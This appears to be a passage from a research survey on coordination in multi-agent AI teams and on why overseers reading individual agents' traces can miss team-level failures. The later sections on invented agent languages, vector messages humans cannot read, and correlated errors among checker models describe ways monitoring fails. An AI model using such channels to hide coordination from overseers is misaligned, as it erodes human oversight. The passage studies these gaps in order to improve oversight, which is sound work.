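The theories add three things to a list of individual intentions: an agreement about how the parts fit together, a reason for each agent to help with the others' parts, and a rule for when anyone may stop. Without these, agent A could rename the field, B could write the program and C could test it, all as intended, and they could still deliver a broken product.

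Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes STEAM, a working system based on these ideas. Tambe's agents flew simulated military helicopters, and their hand-written coordination rules had repeatedly failed in exercises in 1995 and 1996. In one case, a commander ended a battle and flew home without the rest of the company. In another, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. The developers first added a special rule after each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions became more complex. STEAM replaced the special rules with about 300 general ones that apply to any team task.

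Before a joint activity starts, the leader broadcasts a request and waits for every member to confirm. An agent that finds a reason to end the activity must tell the team before stopping. The designer also specifies how roles combine, for example whether the team needs every role or only one, and whether one role depends on another. If the only scout crashes, the other agents can infer that the plan has failed and look for a replacement among themselves.

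STEAM could prevent the renamed-field failure. When an agent announces the end of a joint step, it includes any information the next step needs, so A's announcement would contain the name `contact_number`. But the designer would have to make the renaming a joint step and specify that the following step needs the new name.

Telling everyone everything would be expensive, so STEAM agents send a message only if

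τ · C_mt > C_c

where τ is the probability that the teammates don't already know, C_mt is the cost of poor coordination if they don't, and C_c is the cost of the message. If there is a 10% chance that B doesn't know the new name, and a failed release costs 1,000 times as much as a message, the expected loss is 100 times the cost of the message and A should send it. Tambe's agents used rough values such as "low" and "high" in place of exact numbers. In good visibility, the pilots didn't announce that they had reached points on their route, because their teammates could see this too, but they did announce enemy tanks.

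An overseer can use a STEAM team's joint activities, roles and announcements to follow what the team is trying to do and why it stopped. This account can have gaps, because the rule for sending messages is based only on what teammates are likely to know, not on what the overseer knows. For example, an overseer who can't see out of the cockpit gets no message about the points on the route.

### Learning to coordinate

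Agents can also learn to coordinate by trial and error, without anyone writing a plan. Researchers often train them using centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the learning algorithm can use the full state of the environment and every agent's observations. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method of this kind, QMIX, on battles in the computer game StarCraft II, in which each agent controlled one unit. Each QMIX agent has a neural network that gives a value, Q_a, to every action open to it. A second network combines the agents' values into Q_tot, an estimate of the total reward the team will earn. The combination has to satisfy

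∂Q_tot / ∂Q_a ≥ 0 for every agent a.

The team's value never falls when one agent's value rises, because QMIX allows no negative weights in the second network. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team therefore gets the combination with the highest Q_tot. Eight agents with ten possible actions each have 100 million combinations, but with QMIX they need to compare only 80 individual values, which they can do separately and without exchanging messages.

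The condition excludes some simple problems. Suppose A and B must each choose a field name at the same moment, and the team earns a point only if they match:

| | B uses `phone` | B uses `contact_number` |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses `phone`** | 1 | 0 |
| **A uses `contact_number`** | 0 | 1 |

If A's own value for `phone` is at least as high as its value for `contact_number`, the condition requires the top row to be at least as high as the bottom row in both columns, but it is lower in the right-hand column. If A's value for `contact_number` is higher, the same problem arises in the left-hand column. A fixed ranking of A's actions can't represent these payoffs because A's best choice depends on B's.

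*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows how closely the method can approximate this table. The best fit gives one matching pair its correct value of 1 and the other three combinations a value of ⅓. The agents still choose a matching pair, so the error does little harm here.

It matters more in a game where each agent has three actions. The team earns 8 if both agents choose their first action, loses 12 if only one of them does, and otherwise gets 0. QMIX's best fit values the best combination at −12 instead of 8, so the agents choose actions that earn 0. To value it correctly, QMIX would have to misvalue several others, which would increase the total error. More exploration or computing power would not help. Rashid and colleagues give more weight in training to errors on undervalued combinations. They prove that, with suitable weights, the agents find the best combination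 in an idealised version of the problem. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that QMIX's way of dividing the team's value may not suit every problem.

The three database agents could train on thousands of simulated releases, earning a reward whenever the texts went out correctly. B might learn to look up the field just before submitting its program, because looking it up sooner had often led to failure. An overseer would find no agreement that B should wait. A log could show what B observed and did, and even that B gave waiting a higher value than looking up the field immediately, but no plan or commitment that explained why. The overseer would have to infer the reason by comparing many runs or testing B in altered situations.

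### Coordinating through a shared environment

Some teams coordinate through something all their members can see and change. In a blackboard system, specialised programs work on a shared store of partial results. Each program checks the store for entries it can build on and adds its own, and a control program chooses which one acts next. The design grew out of speech recognition research in the 1970s, where one program might propose words from the sounds and another might look for phrases among those words.

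For the texting product, A could post on the blackboard that `phone` will become `contact_number`, and B would read this before writing its program. If B had already read the old name, the outcome would depend on whether the new entry prompted B to recheck its work. An overseer can read the whole blackboard in one place, but to trace how a result came about, they also need to know which entries each agent used, and the system has to record that separately.

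Rodriguez (2026), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, removes messages and roles altogether. The agents improve a shared piece of work, such as a timetable or a program, that the designer has divided into regions. Each region has a "pressure", a score that rises with the number and seriousness of its faults. The work then proceeds in rounds:

1. Agents propose changes to the regions with high pressure. They see only the region in question, and don't know what the others are proposing.
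2. The system tests each proposal on a separate copy of the work.
3. It applies the proposals that reduce pressure the most, leaving out any that conflict.
4. It leaves the changed regions alone for a while, so that agents turn to other faults.

The system also gradually lowers its confidence in finished regions, so agents eventually re-examine them. This is meant to stop the team from settling too early on a mediocre result.

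Rodriguez proves that the work reaches a stable state if changes in one region don't worsen the others too much. Let n be the number of regions, δ the smallest improvement an accepted change makes in its own region, and ε the most it can alter the pressure of any other region. The proof requires δ > (n − 1)ε, so that each change improves the whole even if it makes every other region slightly worse. Rodriguez tested the method on meeting-scheduling problems, using small language models. In these tests ε was zero, because the pressure of each block of time depended only on the meetings in that block. Teams using the method solved 48.5% of the problems, compared with 11.1% for teams that coordinated by conversation.

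The renamed field doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the database, the program and the tests are three regions, and B has already written a program that requests `phone`. A's renaming might remove one fault from the database but cause one in the program and another in the tests. If the system tests the whole product, it will reject the renaming. It will also reject a change to B's program that requests `contact_number` before the field exists. Each change is harmful without the other, and the agents have no way to propose them together. The team could still rename the field in small steps by temporarily keeping both names, but only if the pressure score rewarded adding the second name.

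Rodriguez concedes that the method gives up some transparency. Agents with joint intentions or SharedPlans can discuss why they are acting and what their teammates have committed to. Pressure-field agents respond to scores without explaining their reasoning or tracking their teammates' intentions. An overseer could read a complete history of accepted and rejected changes, with the effect of each on the score, and still not learn what larger purpose a change served. The change may not have had a larger purpose, since no agent plans beyond its own region.

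### Mechanisms in language-model teams

Most frameworks for language-model teams rely on roles and messages instead. MetaGPT, for example, arranges agents like an assembly line, with roles such as architect, engineer and quality tester. In other teams, an orchestrator works out the tasks as it goes and assigns them to workers. In the database example, it could ask A to rename the field, wait for the reply, and include the new name in its instructions to B. This works well as long as the orchestrator notices that B's task depends on A's. An overseer can see from the instructions and replies what the orchestrator assigned and in what order, but not always why it chose that order.

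A shared task list makes the order explicit. Each entry has an owner, a status and a list of other tasks that must finish first, and agents may take only tasks that are ready to start. If B's program lists the renaming as a prerequisite, B can't begin too early. The designer can also split the program into two tasks, so that only the part that uses the field name has to wait. The list shows an operator who is doing what and what is holding them up. But it contains only the dependencies that someone entered, so if nobody links the renaming to B's program, they could appear as two unrelated tasks that both finished successfully.

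Agents that share files or data also need protection from each other's changes, and the simplest method is a lock. An agent takes the lock on an item before changing it, and any other agent that wants to change the item must wait until the first has finished. This solves the two-deposit problem, because the second program can't read the balance until the first has written the new one. It doesn't necessarily solve the renamed-field problem, because A locks the database layout and B locks its own program file, so neither has to wait for the other. B would also have had to hold a lock on the layout from the look-up until the release, letting others read it but not change it. A might then have waited for hours.

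Locks can also bring a team to a halt. If agent A has locked the database and needs a file that agent B has locked, while B needs the database, both will wait forever. An agent that crashes or fails to release a lock can block the others. Designers can make locks expire after a set time, but a slow agent may then lose its lock halfway through a change. The coding-tool company Cursor found that its agents held locks for too long.

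With optimistic concurrency, agents don't wait for each other. Each item has a version number, which an agent notes when it reads the item. When the agent submits a change, the system accepts it only if the number is still the same. Suppose both deposit programs read version 7 of the balance. The first to finish creates version 8. The system rejects the second program's change, so that program reads the new balance and tries again. This is efficient when clashes are rare, but frequent clashes may force agents to redo a lot of work, which is especially wasteful if each attempt takes an hour.

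A basic version check would still accept B's faulty program, because nobody else has changed B's file. The program is faulty because B relied on an outdated version of the database layout, which B read but did not change. The system can catch this if B's submission also lists the version of the layout B used. It would then find that A had replaced that version and send B back to look up the field again. An overseer could also see from the rejection exactly which outdated information B had used.

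Software teams often give each agent a separate branch, a private copy of the code. When an agent finishes, a version-control program compares its branch and the main copy with the version both started from, then merges the changes. If two agents have edited the same lines in different ways, the program reports a conflict, which a person or another agent has to resolve. Agents can work for a long time without disturbing each other, but incompatible changes may go unnoticed until the merge.

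The problem can stay hidden even after the merge. A edits the file that defines the database, and B adds a new file for the texting program. The changes don't overlap, so they merge without a conflict, but the product breaks. Testing each branch separately wouldn't reveal this, because B's program works with the copy of the database in B's branch. The team has to test the merged version, and C's tests must use the merged database layout. Rodriguez's design leaves a similar gap, because the system tests each change on a separate copy but can then apply several changes together.

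Version control gives overseers a precise history of who changed which lines and when. For the renamed field, they would see that A and B both made reasonable changes and that the changes merged without a conflict. The history doesn't include what each agent read before making its changes, so overseers would have to search B's trace to find the look-up at 10:02.

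## Why understanding each agent is not understanding the team

An overseer who reads the traces from the renamed-field case one by one will find no agent that did anything wrong, even though the product is broken.

Definitions of oversight often start from a single system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A, B and C could each do well by this measure, and the overseer could still not know why customers weren't getting their texts.

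### The argument

The case for treating team transparency as a separate problem rests on three premises:

1. What a team brings about depends on how its agents' actions combine, and often on their order. Renaming a field is harmless, and so is looking up its name, but together they can break a product.
2. No agent's record has to contain that combination. A teammate's action appears in an agent's trace only if a message, a file or a tool's output brought it in.
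3. An overseer who reads the records one at a time learns only what each of them contains.

So an overseer can have complete and honest records, understand all of them, and still not have an explanation of what the team did. This can happen even if no agent lies, makes a mistake or reasons in an alien way.

It shows only that this can happen. If the agents' tasks don't affect one another, reading each agent's trace is enough to understand the team.

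### Two random bits

Suppose two agents each send one random bit, 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The team's result is "different" if the bits differ and "same" if they match. If the overseer reads in agent 1's log that it sent a 1, the chance of "different" is still one half, because agent 2 is equally likely to have sent either bit.

Information theory puts a number on this. The information that a record X carries about a result Y is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about Y:

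I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the result beforehand, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after learning X. Two equally likely results have an uncertainty of 1 bit. After the overseer reads only agent 1's log, the uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the log carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the result. Agent 2's log by itself also carries 0 bits. After the overseer reads both logs, no uncertainty remains, so together they carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

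Even with both logs, an overseer can't work out the result without also knowing that the team compares the bits. In larger teams, even a nearly complete set of records can be useless. If ten agents each send a bit and the result is whether the number of 1s is odd, nine complete logs carry no information about the result.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose agent 2 now always sends the opposite of agent 1's bit. The overseer can predict that the result will be "different" without reading any logs. But each agent's list of bits looks as random as before, so the overseer can't tell from either list alone that the agents have begun to coordinate.

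Real teams are seldom this extreme, and one agent's trace usually gives at least a hint of the outcome.

### The same steps in another order

Order makes no difference to the two bits, but it matters for the renamed field. B looked up the name at 10:02 and A changed it at 10:06. If A had made the change at 10:01 instead, A's trace would be the same apart from the times, and B's would have the same steps with `contact_number` in place of `phone`. In both versions B looks up a name and then uses it, and nothing in the trace is irregular, but the product works only if A changes the name before B looks it up.

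The two cases differ in whether the look-up came before the change, and these events are in different agents' traces. A database log that recorded reads as well as changes would contain both events, which is a good reason to keep such logs. They can't help with every pair of events, because the order of some pairs can't be recovered.

### Dividing the credit

One response is to measure each agent's share in what the team achieved. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to do this for groups of any kind in 1953. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time, and note how much the group's result improves when each one joins. A member's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders of joining. For a team of n agents,

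φᵢ = (1 / n!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of agents that joined before agent i, and v is the value of what a set of agents can achieve.

Suppose two agents earn one point together and nothing apart. If agent 1 joins first, it adds nothing and agent 2 adds the whole point. In the other order, agent 1 adds the point. Each agent therefore gets one half. This seems fair, but very different teams get the same division:

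| Team | Agent 1 alone | Agent 2 alone | Both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent has half of a password | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Each agent has the whole password | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ |
| Each agent does a separate half of the job | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ |

Losing an agent would ruin the team in the top row, make no difference in the middle row and halve the output in the bottom row. The Shapley values don't distinguish these cases, so they don't show how the agents depend on each other.

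Shapley values also omit the order of events. If the result is the broken product, A and B each get half the blame and C gets none. An overseer could not tell from these numbers that making the same change five minutes earlier would have prevented the failure, because the calculation considers the order in which agents join the team, not the order in which they act. Calculating the values exactly also requires knowing what every possible subset of the team would have done. Ten agents have 1,024 subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

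### Information that only the group carries

Partial information decomposition does distinguish the teams in the table. As Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain, it divides the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Redundant information (Red) is available from either source, unique information (Un₁ or Un₂) from only one of them, and synergistic information (Syn) only from both together. Agent 1 alone carries Red + Un₁, and agent 2 alone carries Red + Un₂. In the two-bit example both sums are zero, so the whole bit is synergy. If each agent had already held the result, the whole bit would have been redundancy.

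Three equations are not enough to determine the four unknown parts, so researchers have to add a rule. A common one sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of the amounts of information that each source carries about the target alone. This can give odd answers. Suppose the target consists of two unrelated bits and each agent knows one of them. Each agent carries 1 bit alone and they carry 2 together, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, although the agents share no information and neither needs the other to interpret its own bit. Riedl and Rosas accept that no single rule is best for every purpose.

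*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied the method to teams of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the team won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and didn't know how many teammates they had. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total can swing back and forth past the target, so the team needs members that react differently.

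Riedl ran 200 teams under each of three sets of instructions: plain instructions, instructions that gave each agent its own personality and background, and instructions that did this and also told agents to think about what the others might do. Riedl measured synergy as how much two agents' current guesses together revealed about the pair's next guesses, beyond what either revealed alone, and compared this with shuffled data. Synergy appeared under all three sets of instructions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but teams with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that a team needs members that work toward the same target and also complement each other.

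When agents had to think about their teammates, any three agents' guesses helped to predict the team's next error, but hardly better than the best two of those guesses did. An overseer of those teams could have got most of this predictive information by comparing agents in pairs.

Riedl measured synergy in pairs because the full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, but this misses any synergy that exists only in larger groups. In the example with ten random bits, every pair would score zero. Single runs are also hard to assess. In a second test of whether the team's error predicts its own future better than the separate agents do, about 3.5% of the individual teams gave a statistically significant result, no more than chance would produce. The evidence came from pooling hundreds of teams, but an overseer usually has one run to explain.

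Even a perfect measurement could show only that the agents' records together contain information they don't contain separately. It would not identify that information or predict what the team will do next, which is most of what an overseer wants to know. The result also depends on which parts, target and timescale the researcher chooses, and the theory doesn't determine those choices.

### Agreement that confirms little

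Riedl and Rosas note that perfect copies can supply only redundant information. This matters because many teams consist of several instances of one model. When three agents check a revenue figure and all approve it, an overseer is likely to treat their agreement as confirmation. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes, and no agent's trace shows whether they do.

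Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of false claims that two checkers both accept:

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%. If they always err together, both accept 10%, and the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

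The figure of 0.36 is Gorbett and colleagues' average for pairs of models from the same family, using one of their methods for reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. The average for pairs from different families was 0.26, but mixing families did little to reduce shared mistakes. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with this method and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

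Larger surveys support this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them, so there is little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent. None of these comparisons used exact copies of a model. The closest was between two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, whose wrong answers matched 97% of the time. Copies of one model presumably share at least as many errors when they see the same material, although different instructions or sources could make their errors differ.

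Adding more checkers doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

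*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that measuring the correlation between each pair of agents still doesn't reveal how often the whole team fails together. In a variant of the two-bit example, three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. In one such team, the number of wrong agents is always even, so all three are never wrong at once. In another, the number is always odd, and all three are wrong a quarter of the time. Comparing pairs of agents cannot distinguish these teams. When Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems, all 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% implied by the pairwise correlations.

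Overseers can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. If two agents each accept both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they must share a mistake. But if both accept only the false statement, their verdicts are consistent, and an overseer who doesn't know the right answer can't tell them from correct ones.

### Messages and reasoning that people cannot read

In the cases so far, the overseer could read everything the agents wrote, but agents can also coordinate in a form that people can't follow. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), one model described one of ten images so that another could pick it out. Some of the GPT-4o models were told to invent a concise language for this. With messages about ten characters long, receivers that knew the invented language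 identified 89% of a set of flags, compared with 79% when the messages used ordinary words. Receivers that didn't know about the invented language scored 10 to 15 percentage points lower on flags than those that did, and 30 to 40 points lower on pictures of simple shapes. An overseer is in much the same position as the receivers that didn't know. The models also coined words without being told to, but mostly when they had to describe an image in a single word. Some of these words, such as "Surfdog", are easy to guess, but others, such as "blorple", aren't.

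Some teams of agents communicate without words. A language model computes with long lists of numbers, called vectors, and converts them into text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen systems in which one agent passes its internal vectors directly to another. This saves the time spent writing and reading text. It can also preserve details that a short message would omit, such as the alternatives the sender considered and how uncertain it was. A token conveys at most about 17 bits, while the vector it is produced from takes up more than 40,000, though much of that may be of no use to the receiver. In one setting tested in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), such messages outperformed text in 33 of 36 combinations of tasks and models.

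When agents exchange vectors instead of text, nobody else can read the exchange. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that a shared language normally lets bystanders follow a conversation. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the work, and vectors for intermediate messages that the user doesn't need to see. But agents settle who does what in intermediate messages, so these are often what an overseer of the team most needs to read, even if the user doesn't.

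In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether these messages mattered by replacing them and observing what the receiver did. In one test, only the sender knew some invented facts, and the receiver had to answer a four-option question about them. It was right every time with the real message, but only about 24% of the time, close to guessing, when the message contained irrelevant facts. On a set of medical exam questions, blanking out the message cut the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but substituting a message about a different question cut it by only 0.4. The receiver needed a message of the usual form but hardly used its content. Someone who knew only that the team did better with messages could easily have concluded that its members were sharing ideas. Such experiments can show whether a message mattered without translating it, but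 they require repeated runs and access to the models' internals.

Individual agents are also becoming harder to understand. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning.

### Is it only a matter of volume?

In many cases, the problem is simply that overseers have too much to read. Better tools are enough to solve this when the records contain the relevant events and somebody knows what to look for. For example, a program that merged the agents' traces and searched for look-ups that a later change had made obsolete would find the renamed field in seconds.

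The two-bit example, however, involves hardly any reading, and spending longer on one log doesn't help. The number of combinations to consider grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more. Tools also can't search for an event that nobody recorded, such as an agent reading an unlogged file.

### Would an orchestrator see everything?

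If an orchestrator received both bits and compared them, its trace would contain the full explanation. The same is true of any team in which everything an agent's work depends on passes through the orchestrator, provided the orchestrator records what it combined and how.

Agents often affect each other without exchanging messages. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which three agents plan a trip under one orchestrator. The booking agent reserves a hotel. The budget agent cancels it and books a cheaper one, while the calendar agent arranges appointments around the original reservation. All three could report success to the orchestrator, because the conflict is in the bookings rather than in their reports. A designer could require every booking and look-up to go through the orchestrator, but the orchestrator might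 then become a bottleneck.

Some designers have reasons to do without an orchestrator. In Rodriguez's scheduling tests, teams under hierarchical control solved only 1.5% of the problems, far fewer than teams that worked through a shared timetable, though the task suited the timetable method well. The timetable teams had no orchestrator whose trace an overseer could read. Rodriguez also fed successful changes back to the agents as examples, so one agent could influence another without sending it a message.

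### Is checking the result enough?

For some work, checking the result is enough. A timetable without clashes or a computer-checked proof is good however the team produced it. A user can ignore the team's inner workings if the check covers everything that matters and a failure is easy to undo.

Many checks fall short of this. C's tests could pass because C had built a practice database with the old field name. Checkers that are language models may make the same mistakes as the team. A check of the final itinerary wouldn't detect the fee for cancelling the first hotel, and it would come too late for an operator to prevent the cancellation. A failed check also doesn't identify which agent or step caused the problem.

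A successful check can also give false confidence about the future. Suppose A happens to rename the field a minute before B looks it up. The product passes the same tests as it would if the agents had agreed to work in that order, but next time B may look up the field first and get the old name.

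## Controlled experiments with teams of language-model agents

To isolate the effect of organisation, controlled experiments give a team and a single agent the same tasks, model, instructions and tools. Both also need comparable computation, which is harder to arrange. Five agents that talk for three rounds call their model fifteen times, while a single agent may call it once.

### Why unequal computation misleads

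A language model's answers vary between attempts. If it answers a question five times and a program picks the most common answer, the result is usually better than a single attempt, even though no agents have communicated. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how much this matters, using results from Choi and colleagues' tests of five-agent debates, averaged over 14 combinations of a model and a test.

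| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent, one attempt | 67.0% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate | 71.5% |
| Five separate attempts, majority vote | 74.7% |

The debates scored 4.5 percentage points higher than a single attempt, but on average 3 points lower than a majority vote on the answers the same five agents gave in the first round, before they read each other's messages. The discussion itself therefore does not seem to have helped on average. One of the 14 combinations accounts for about half of the 3-point difference, but without it the debates still show no average gain over the vote.

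Five attempts are not even a full match for the debate, because debating agents also have to read. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, they use as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt. For five agents and two rounds, with prompts and answers of equal length (r = ½), k = 10 + 20 × ½ = 20. A fair opponent for this debate would be a vote among 20 attempts.

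Researchers can rarely equalise tokens, time and money at once, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule that doesn't require it. Researchers can rule out a gain from teamwork if a single agent, or a vote among separate attempts, does at least as well as the team with no more computation. To establish a gain, the team must beat a baseline that had at least as much computation.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt and a result for repeated attempts was also reported. In 53 of them, the team's advantage disappeared against repeated attempts. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average when compared with repeated attempts or a matched budget. These figures don't show how often teams help in general, because the first five studies did not come from a systematic search and six of the nine were sceptical audits.

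Information theory suggests one reason for such results. Let S be the material that every agent has read, and Y the right answer. If no agent has any further evidence, the agents produce their messages M from S and chance alone, so

I(Y; M | S) = 0

and the messages carry no information about the answer beyond what S already contains. Discussion can still help agents make better use of S, but so can a longer attempt or another try. Teams have better prospects if their members hold different evidence, make different mistakes, or can check their work against something outside the team, such as a program that runs tests.

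### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison so far in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They tested a single agent and the four team arrangements (independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. To even out the computation, the researchers allowed the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member.

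The table gives average success rates for the single agents and two of the team arrangements.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
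| Fixing software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Decentralised teams scored 34.7% on web research and 66.4% on office tasks, slightly better than single agents. Every kind of team did much better than single agents on financial research and much worse on Minecraft. Averaged over all the benchmarks, teams and single agents performed almost equally well.

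The agents' traces help explain the two extremes. A single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move the stone to the crafting grid and make the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the look-up was instant and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third agent's task was necessary, and the team used much of its budget on messages about the other two tasks. In financial research, by contrast, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to study these subjects one at a time and explored each less deeply.

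Teams also needed many more turns than single agents, which averaged 7.2 per task. Centralised teams averaged 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. When the budget is fixed, each extra agent leaves less computation for the others. Kim and colleagues varied the number of agents from one to nine with two Gemini models. Teams using the weaker model did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams using the stronger one did best with fewer.

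### Organisation or extra effort

Centralised teams gained about 28 percentage points over single agents on financial research. Independent teams gained about 20 points, although their members never communicated. Most of the improvement therefore came from having several agents research in parallel. The orchestrator and its messages can account for at most about 8 points.

The computation may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues report a matched average of about 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But centralised teams had almost the same overall success rate as single agents and only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, which suggests that they used about three times as many tokens. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) also points out that Kim and colleagues don't describe enforcing a token limit during a run. If the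 teams did use more tokens, their failure in Minecraft is more convincing, but their success in financial research is harder to attribute to how they were organised. It would also have been useful to compare the teams with a vote among several single agents, which Kim and colleagues didn't do.

Gains from better tools can also be mistaken for gains from teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which teams designed automatically around GPT-5 solved between 20% and 63% of the problems on one benchmark, at costs of $427 to $9,239. Repeated attempts by a single agent solved 57%. A hand-built team with tools made for the task solved 96.5% for $555. The tools probably contributed more to that result than the agents' conversation did.

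Mixing different models, which also doesn't require reorganising the team, helped little in Kim and colleagues' preliminary test on web research. Centralised teams of mixed models scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger member.

### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. It would be easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but the figure is an estimate, based on the agents' traces, of how much extra work failures between agents caused. The overall success rates show a much smaller difference:

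| Arrangement | Trace-based amplification | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The trace-based figure is hard to interpret for independent teams, because their members exchange no messages and so cannot make coordination errors. It also had no significant effect on performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for the other measurements. However, they found that higher amplification was associated with lower success on tasks that single agents usually completed, and the journal version retains this result.

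The types of error are more informative. In independent teams, agents overlooked something already established at a rate of 24.1%. An orchestrator that compared the workers' findings reduced this to 8.3%, and the rate of contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. Hybrid teams also had an orchestrator, but their extra channels led to misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

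### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues' main practical proposal is that adding agents is unlikely to help if a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of a set of tasks.

The threshold comes from a statistical model that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms, based on measurements such as the capability of the language model and the number of tools. Two terms determine whether adding agents helps:

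0.040 · log(1 + n) − 0.236 · P · log(1 + n)

Here n is the number of agents, and P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The first term is a small benefit from adding agents, and the second is a penalty that grows with P. They cancel when P = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of them. But each pairing used only 20 tasks, so a measured success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Yang and Shi note that the test also compared the single agent with whichever of the four teams did best. A developer who builds only one team may not have chosen the best one.

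The position of the threshold is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient is exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.7 above it. Results from the same benchmark also tend to resemble each other, and when Kim and colleagues adjusted for this, the second coefficient was no longer statistically significant. The remaining link, between a single agent's success rate and success in general, shows that some tasks are easier for everyone, which doesn't by itself imply a threshold.

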